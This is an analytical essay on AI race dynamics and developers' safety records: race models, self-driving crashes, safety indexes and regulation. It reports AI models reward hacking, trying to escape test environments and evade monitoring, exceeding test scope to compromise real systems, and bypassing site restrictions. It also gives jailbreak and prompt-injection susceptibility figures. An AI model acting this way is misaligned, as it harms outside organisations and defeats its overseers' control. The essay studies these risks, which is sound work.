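- A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, for "enmity", measures how much teams hate to lose.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

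*s = μ ÷ (en)*

or the teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, the balance is at *s = c ÷ (en − e + 1)*. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses *s = Δ ÷ e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

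| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In the paper's model, teams that know more about their capabilities take more risks, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that learns it is weak or has a close rival has more reason to take risks.

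The model fits the laggard argument poorly, because the most capable team always wins and so causes every disaster. When teams know their own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions, but they lose the race, so their carelessness causes no disaster. A rival can still reduce safety by being close behind. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. An accident investigator would blame the leader, though its rival's progress was part of the cause.

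These results depend heavily on the assumption that only the first AI matters. If several developers can each cause a catastrophe, the multiplication formula is a better guide.

### Longer races

In newer models, developers can speed up, slow down or stop in response to what they see their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly, they may keep racing until a disaster happens.

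A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds safety research that advances at a steady pace. The paper found that firms always race when the danger is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. When firms hold back, the one that is behind still develops at full speed, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. The follower's haste does no harm until it takes the lead, because in both models, firms with equal technology are equally dangerous. The models therefore leave out the difference in care between firms that the laggard argument is about.

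Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asked what one careful developer can achieve alone. Three evenly matched labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the labs race:

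| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows almost to a stop | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three | 6% |

The 75 percent figure comes from a forecasting group's scenario. Gan also tried 25 percent, which a common rule for all three labs cuts to about 4 percent. The comparison between slowing one lab and slowing all three is more useful than any of these percentages. Slowing one lab has only about a quarter of the effect of the common rule, even though its rivals slow down a little in response.

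More competitors can also make each one less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

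#### Does falling behind make people careless?

One experiment gives some support to the idea that a developer's position in a race affects how careful it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for a race lasting at least five rounds. A "safe" choice moved a player one step. An "unsafe" choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

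The predictions registered in advance failed. Players did not behave noticeably more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose "unsafe" after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was strong, but the effect of being behind was much less certain, since it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a danger they share with everyone.

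Countries that are behind may have less reason to take risks if they have little chance of catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a country with weaker technology does not deploy a dangerous system before catching up, provided the country is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate.

### What happens when developers share safety know-how

Heparin became safer once the FDA published its tests for contamination, because manufacturers could not use a better test to make a more powerful drug. AI developers might be able to use better safety methods to build more powerful systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes Robert Trager and colleagues' model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every developer. A developer can use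 it to make the same system safer, or to build a more powerful system that is as risky as the old one. Competition pushes developers towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

The exception is a developer that cares so little about safety that it has already pushed performance as far as is practical. It has nothing left to gain by taking more risk, so a better safety method makes its systems safer. If the model is right, sharing know-how helps most with the developers that worry Amodei, and less with moderately careful ones, which still have room to trade safety for performance. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the limit on performance, which would weaken the result.

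In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels only part of the benefit. A 25 percent gain in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if no lab changed speed, but because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Gan uses the same model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Even if such audits made every lab raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in a race would still be 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to about 4 percent.

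In this model, if every lab published its discoveries about capability immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan notes that real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read the results too. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety advances also make AI more capable. A developer that shares them may strengthen a careless rival.

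*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that under many assumptions it is safer to subsidise the developer that cares less about safety, because the more careful one will sacrifice less safety to keep up. The result holds only if all the developers want performance for its own sake.

A leader can also ask for something in return for its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) showed that a leader and a follower can sometimes keep such a bargain without outside enforcement. The follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries. Ukraine similarly agreed to close Chernobyl in return for grants and loans.

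### How AI differs from the older industries

#### Harm that stays local and harm that spreads

Chernobyl did its worst damage near the plant, even though its fallout crossed borders. An escaped AI system could copy itself to computers anywhere, and much of the harm could fall on people who never used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such harm to others as a market failure, because the developer does not pay the full cost of its product.

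When harm would be global, it is tempting to let others pay for safety, but powerful countries also have a reason to pay for other people's safety, since they would be among the victims. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state may gain enough from a global benefit to provide it regardless of what others contribute. American utilities helped police one another for much the same reason, although they all answered to one regulator.

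#### Whether a careless developer can be highly capable

Sresan and OceanGate were small firms that would never have led their industries. If carelessness usually goes with poor engineering, careless AI developers will tend to have weak systems, so they matter less when accidents are weighted by severity. Carlsmith observes that responsible developers often have more talent, which supports the same conclusion.

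*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and remained one of the world's largest carmakers. Boeing remained a very large company after the 737 MAX crashes. In July 2025, xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while its chatbot, Grok, was reportedly still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

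Three selected examples show that capable companies can be careless, but not how often this happens. They also don't support the claim that careful developers are safe. The essay argues that no team using today's methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and it calls the more cautious companies reckless too.

#### Accidents that teach

Older industries learned much of what they know from disasters. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led to safety tests for new drugs in the United States, and the Three Mile Island accident led to the creation of INPO. If an AI catastrophe permanently took control away from humans, nobody could apply the lesson. Less careful developers would have to adopt the leaders' standards before the first such catastrophe, whereas most of the programmes in older industries began after a disaster.

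Developers can still learn from smaller AI accidents. Researchers at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a training reward by mistake, and overnight their model learned to write sexual and hateful text. They could see what had gone wrong and fix it. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning. Secrecy can also prevent learning, as when operators of RBMK nuclear reactors learned little from the accident at Leningrad because nobody told them its cause.

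Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Holding back helps only if the rival's mistake is survivable. They also found that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more similar, which is a second reason to worry about shared techniques.

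#### Software that people can copy or steal

Someone who steals an AI model's files needs only enough computers to run it, whereas someone who steals the plans for a reactor still has to build it. Theft could therefore give a careless group the most capable system in the world without any of its developer's caution. In the example of ten developers, a laggard whose weak systems could do a tenth as much harm as the others' would account for about a third of the expected harm. If it stole a leading model, its share would rise to 85 percent.

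Copying can also spread safety. A small developer could use a careful developer's model instead of training its own, and a company that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas engineers had to refit the RBMK reactors one at a time. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot make them install the correction or stop using the faulty version. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX because they knew who owned the planes and could see if one took off.

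#### Defending against other people's accidents

A well-run reactor cannot contain an explosion at a badly run one, but a careful developer's AI might be able to limit the damage from another developer's, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before a runaway system exploits them. If such defences stopped 82 percent of the laggard's catastrophes, its risk would fall from 5 percent a year to 0.9 percent, equal to the combined risk from the nine careful developers.

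This works only if the defenders' own systems are aligned and the defenders have a large enough lead. Defence may also be harder than attack, because an engineered virus needs to get past only one country's precautions, while defenders have to protect people everywhere.

Some people expect that the first extremely powerful system, if aligned, will prevent any dangerous successor. The risk then depends mainly on which developer is first. Suppose two careful developers each have a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system, and a third, less careful developer has a 90 percent chance. If all three are equally likely to be first, the chance that the first system is misaligned is 37 percent, and the less careful developer accounts for 82 percent of that risk. If the less careful developer has only a 5 percent chance of being first, the risk falls to 14 percent and its share to 32 percent.

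#### Whether unsafe products fail commercially

Some people argue on economic grounds that unsafe technologies should do limited damage. If flying were so dangerous that the risk outweighed the benefit, people would stop flying. Accidents with a technology can therefore make the world much worse only if they mainly hurt people who don't use it. Even then, the more often a product fails, the less anyone wants to build or use it, and the more reason engineers have to fix the faults. They accept that weapons are an exception, because a government facing an invasion will tolerate a lot of danger to have a deterrent.

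The usual reply is that competition can outweigh the fear of accidents. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air although it knew they might crash, as one did near its base at Thule, on Danish territory. Denmark officially banned nuclear weapons there and could do little to make the flights safer. Companies face a milder version of this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

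Markets are also bad at penalizing products for the risk of a rare catastrophe. Customers soon notice a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but one with a small chance of causing a disaster may work well for them until it does. The developer also has too little financial incentive to prevent the disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

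A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would make all frontier developers jointly liable for damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. This would give them a reason to watch one another, as American reactor owners do. Joint liability would not deter developers from risking a catastrophe so severe that no court could collect the money afterwards.

I think the economic argument is strongest for frequent accidents that hurt customers and weakest for the kind of loss of control that Amodei worries about.

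#### Catastrophes without competition

Some deadly accidents happened where nobody was racing to beat a rival. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores because of poor maintenance and a procedural mistake, killing at least 66 people. The Chernobyl plant belonged to a state monopoly. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by the time Challenger exploded.

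The race models do not explain such cases well. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals would take every precaution and never have a disaster. This assumes that the team knows how to be safe and acts like a single sensible person. The Soviet nuclear programme did not fit that description. If AI accidents are partly "normal" in Perrow's sense, ending the race would not remove that part of the risk.

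Accidents at organisations without rivals don't show that competition is unimportant, because such organisations can still be under pressure. Chernobyl's staff had production targets, and NASA had a launch schedule to keep.

#### AI as a normal technology

Contrary to the assumptions behind most of these models, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It predicts that the effects on society will take decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology. Factory owners, for example, took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity. The essay also predicts that caution will slow AI down most where mistakes are most dangerous, as it has with self-driving cars.

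If this is right, AI resembles the older industries more than the race models suggest. Most of the risk would come from how hospitals, banks and airlines use AI, and their regulators could apply the rules they already have. The essay recommends making society more resilient, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

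Users are not always cautious, as one of the essay's own examples shows. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing, partly because it took account of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in use it missed two thirds of the cases.

A bigger problem is the claim that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated computer systems in 2026 while a program was still grading their work. The agents could reach outsiders without any customer adopting them, so caution among customers would not have prevented the attack.

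## Safety differences among AI developers so far

The race models predict outcomes from an assumed level of care for each developer. There is now some evidence of how careful real AI developers are. The best of it comes from self-driving cars, because outsiders can count the crashes.

### Self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, discarding its record of her movement each time. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognized that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid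 reacting to false alarms. The employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

The NTSB named the test driver's inattention as the immediate cause of the crash and attributed many of the other causes to Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager and rarely checked the recordings of its test drivers. It switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

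Evidence from before the accident shows that Uber lagged behind. According to the New York Times, Uber was struggling in early 2018 to reach 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, Google's sister company, had averaged about 5,600 in California in 2017. The two companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but that can hardly explain a 430-fold gap. Days before the crash, a manager at Uber had also emailed executives to warn that the cars were having accidents too often.

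Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is a less clear case. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's early accounts left out the dragging, and California suspended its permits three weeks later. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a criminal fine.

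A warning had come in August, when California asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But in September Cruise had published figures in which its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers. Those figures may well have been right, but a low rate of ordinary crashes is weak evidence of how a company will handle a rare and serious one.

#### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It estimates the difference at 841 injury-causing crashes, which implies that its cars were in roughly 185.

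Independent researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the results by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The true advantage may be larger, because driverless car companies must report nearly every crash, while human drivers leave many unreported. According to CBT News, the institute estimates that human drivers fail to report half of all property-damage crashes and a third of injury crashes.

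Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for anyone to say much about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the same distance. The cars also keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

#### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers, not with Uber's or Cruise's cars. Uber was testing an early system in 2018 with a person at the wheel, while Waymo's numbers come mostly from a mature service several years later. One death in Uber's two or three million autonomous miles is also a very small sample. At the average American rate, the chance of at least one death in that distance is about 3 percent, so bad luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

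The Uber case is persuasive because Uber had chosen to give up two safeguards that might have saved Herzberg, the second crew member and the factory braking. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. That left Waymo with a much larger share of the miles, and therefore of the crashes. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, even though the rate per mile fell.

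### How often models cheat

General-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and software agents, have no equivalent of crashes per mile. Researchers measure their behaviour on set tasks instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of "reward hacking", meaning that an agent exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 ordinary scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

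| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which seems to support the laggard argument. Google's results weaken that support, because it has models near both ends of the ranking. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 percentage points apart, almost as far as the best and worst models overall, which are 62 points apart. Flash is Google's cheaper, faster line, and 3.8 is the earlier generation, so Google may have learned how to reduce cheating in between, or may have put less effort into the cheaper product. Either way, anyone who labelled Google careful or careless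 would be badly wrong about one of these two models.

The worst models also included open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

#### From cheating to catastrophe

An agent that fakes a passing result on a coding task does little harm. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model may also misbehave when more is at stake. Some experimental evidence supports this view. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that had loopholes. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, interfere with its own reward and get around monitoring. Several of the company's public models did much less of this in the same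 simulations.

So a high cheating rate is a plausible sign of careless training, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety. The deliberately corrupted model is an extreme case, and it misbehaved in simulations that another AI ran. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.8 percent is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one scoring 8 percent, let alone ten times less likely.

Results also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, and according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get around the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, counts only the cheating its current tool detects,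 so a model that cheats more cleverly could score better. NIST warns that its counts are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

### Grades for the developers

Other ratings try to judge the company behind the model. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic at 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Three companies, xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe), received failing grades.

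The top three had also been clearly ahead of the rest in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The ranking is less stable lower down. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Either a company's real level of care can change that much in about half a year, in which case a list of the least careful companies goes out of date quickly, or the movement is partly noise in the grading.

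OpenAI and Anthropic do well on both the index and the cheating test, and xAI does badly on both. But the index's grades also cover things like whistleblower policies and military contracts, which may have little to do with whether a model escapes control. On "existential safety", the category most closely related to catastrophe, no company got better than a C−, and the reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Trusting the reviewers' ranking is also a reason to take seriously their view that even the leading companies do too little. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it has no reason to flatter any of the companies.

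#### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published tests of models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

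Those differences are large, but the results are more than a year old. They also concern misuse by people more than a system pursuing its own goals. The testers' government regards China as its main rival in AI. For open-weight models, the first figure matters less than it seems, because a determined user can download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, however good they were.

Chinese researchers test for much the same dangers as Western laboratories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for cyberattack skills, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Researchers in China therefore know about these dangers, even where companies have not published a policy for acting on that knowledge.

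### Failures at the top-ranked companies

The 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, before the most serious known incidents came to light, so its ranking cannot have taken them into account. The two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had those incidents.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an exercise connected to the internet. Anthropic's models, which had been told they were offline, gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic eventually found four such incidents, the earliest from January.

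A separate incident occurred during AISI's tests, which were deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model went beyond the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, from ordinary tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude had worked around restrictions on websites or submitted things it should not have, and some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access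 for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) links the report to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

#### Set-up or model?

Anthropic's explanation changed much as INSAG's account of Chernobyl did. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the setting was a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it blamed two faults in the models themselves: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

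Researchers restarted the most worrying run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it.

Anthropic had not found anything this severe in its checks before release, partly because it had never tested its models in an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Baxter had the same problem with heparin. In a recreation of the exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, down from 80 percent. But Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

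Ordinary carelessness explains some of it. Anthropic relied mainly on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. It also created training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month to repair the system, and it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic, although a leader, was not keeping up with its own standards.

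#### Who looks for incidents

The leading companies may have more known incidents because they look harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one incident. The second covered about 481 million. A developer that never searches will have nothing to report. The leading companies also run more of the tests in which incidents happen, often with safeguards off and instructions to attack something.

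The incidents weaken the premise that careful developers produce aligned systems, but they cannot show that Anthropic and OpenAI are more dangerous than xAI or DeepSeek. Anthropic itself calls the behaviour misaligned, though it stresses that the models stuck to their assigned tasks, never hid evidence and showed no sign of wider goals.

### The leaders get there first

The companies with the best safety ratings also have the most capable systems, including some they have not released. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on models that, with safeguards off, found their own way through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by some months.

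Weighting by severity therefore shifts some of the risk back to the leaders. The delay matters too. Suppose AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe when the leaders reach a certain level, and the laggards reach the same level six months later. For those six months the leaders carry all of the risk. If both groups' monthly risks then stay constant, and the laggards' is *r* times the leaders', the laggards' share of expected catastrophes passes half after

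*t = 6r ÷ (r − 1) months*

With *r* at 10, that takes 6.7 months, or about three weeks after the laggards catch up. With *r* at 2, it takes a year. A short lead gives little lasting protection from a reckless follower, but it means the leaders face each new danger first. If the danger keeps growing with capability, that will always be the case, and the laggards might never reach half.

### Are the leaders' standards spreading?

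AI developers differ in the safety policies they have published. In its safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks and updated them as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published none, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one.

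The frameworks often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Such a framework resembles the Responsible Care codes, which a chemical company could follow without becoming any safer.

Leading developers have also lowered their standards. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic warned that if it paused alone, rivals with weaker protections would set the pace of development. That may be right,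 but it means that concern about less careful developers has become a reason for a leading one to promise less.

#### What outsiders can enforce

| | Who takes part | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies by 2024 | No outside inspector | None in law |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that put models on the EU market; signing the code is optional | European Commission | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
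| California's frontier AI law | Mainly developers with annual sales above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members share research and have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. Like INPO, the forum circulates warnings, but it does not inspect its members. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six.

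The EU's rules go further. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and puts extra duties on its developer even before anyone uses the model for something risky. The code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties, which apply even to developers who choose not to sign it.

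| Developer | Rank in the 2026 index | EU code, at its launch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Signed (Google) |
| Meta | 4 | Refused |
| Z.ai, Alibaba | 5 and 6 | Not among the signatories |
| xAI | 7 | Signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 8 | Not among the signatories |
| Mistral | 9 | Signed |

Whether a company signed the code was a poor predictor of the reviewers' opinion of it. Mistral signed the whole code and ranked last, while Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and ranked ahead of five others. Mistral is based in Paris and has most of its market in Europe, so it had more reason to please the European Commission than a company in Hangzhou did.

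California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise safety concerns. Companies largely decide what their frameworks contain, and the law does not require an independent audit. A developer that breaks an ambitious commitment could therefore get into more trouble than one that keeps a weak commitment. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread the framework.

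For a company with annual sales of $500 million, California's maximum fine for a violation is 0.2 percent of those sales, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent.

#### Changes in 2026

The biggest legal change came in August, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Until then, it could do little more than ask them to comply. In September, xAI joined better-rated American companies in signing a voluntary White House accord, but no Chinese or European developer signed it.

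Standards can also spread through the conditions a developer sets for its testing partners. In response to the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of conditions. Tests should normally run without internet access, and the partner should confirm this before each one. The instructions must state what the model may and may not touch, and a live monitor should end any run that exceeds those limits. Airlines similarly demand safety audits from partners. Anthropic's approach works because the testers want access to its models, so it doesn't affect rival developers.

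Courts could put some pressure on rivals. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a cheap precaution that leading developers have published. Such a lawsuit would worry a company with large assets in the United States far more than a small foreign one that gives its models away.
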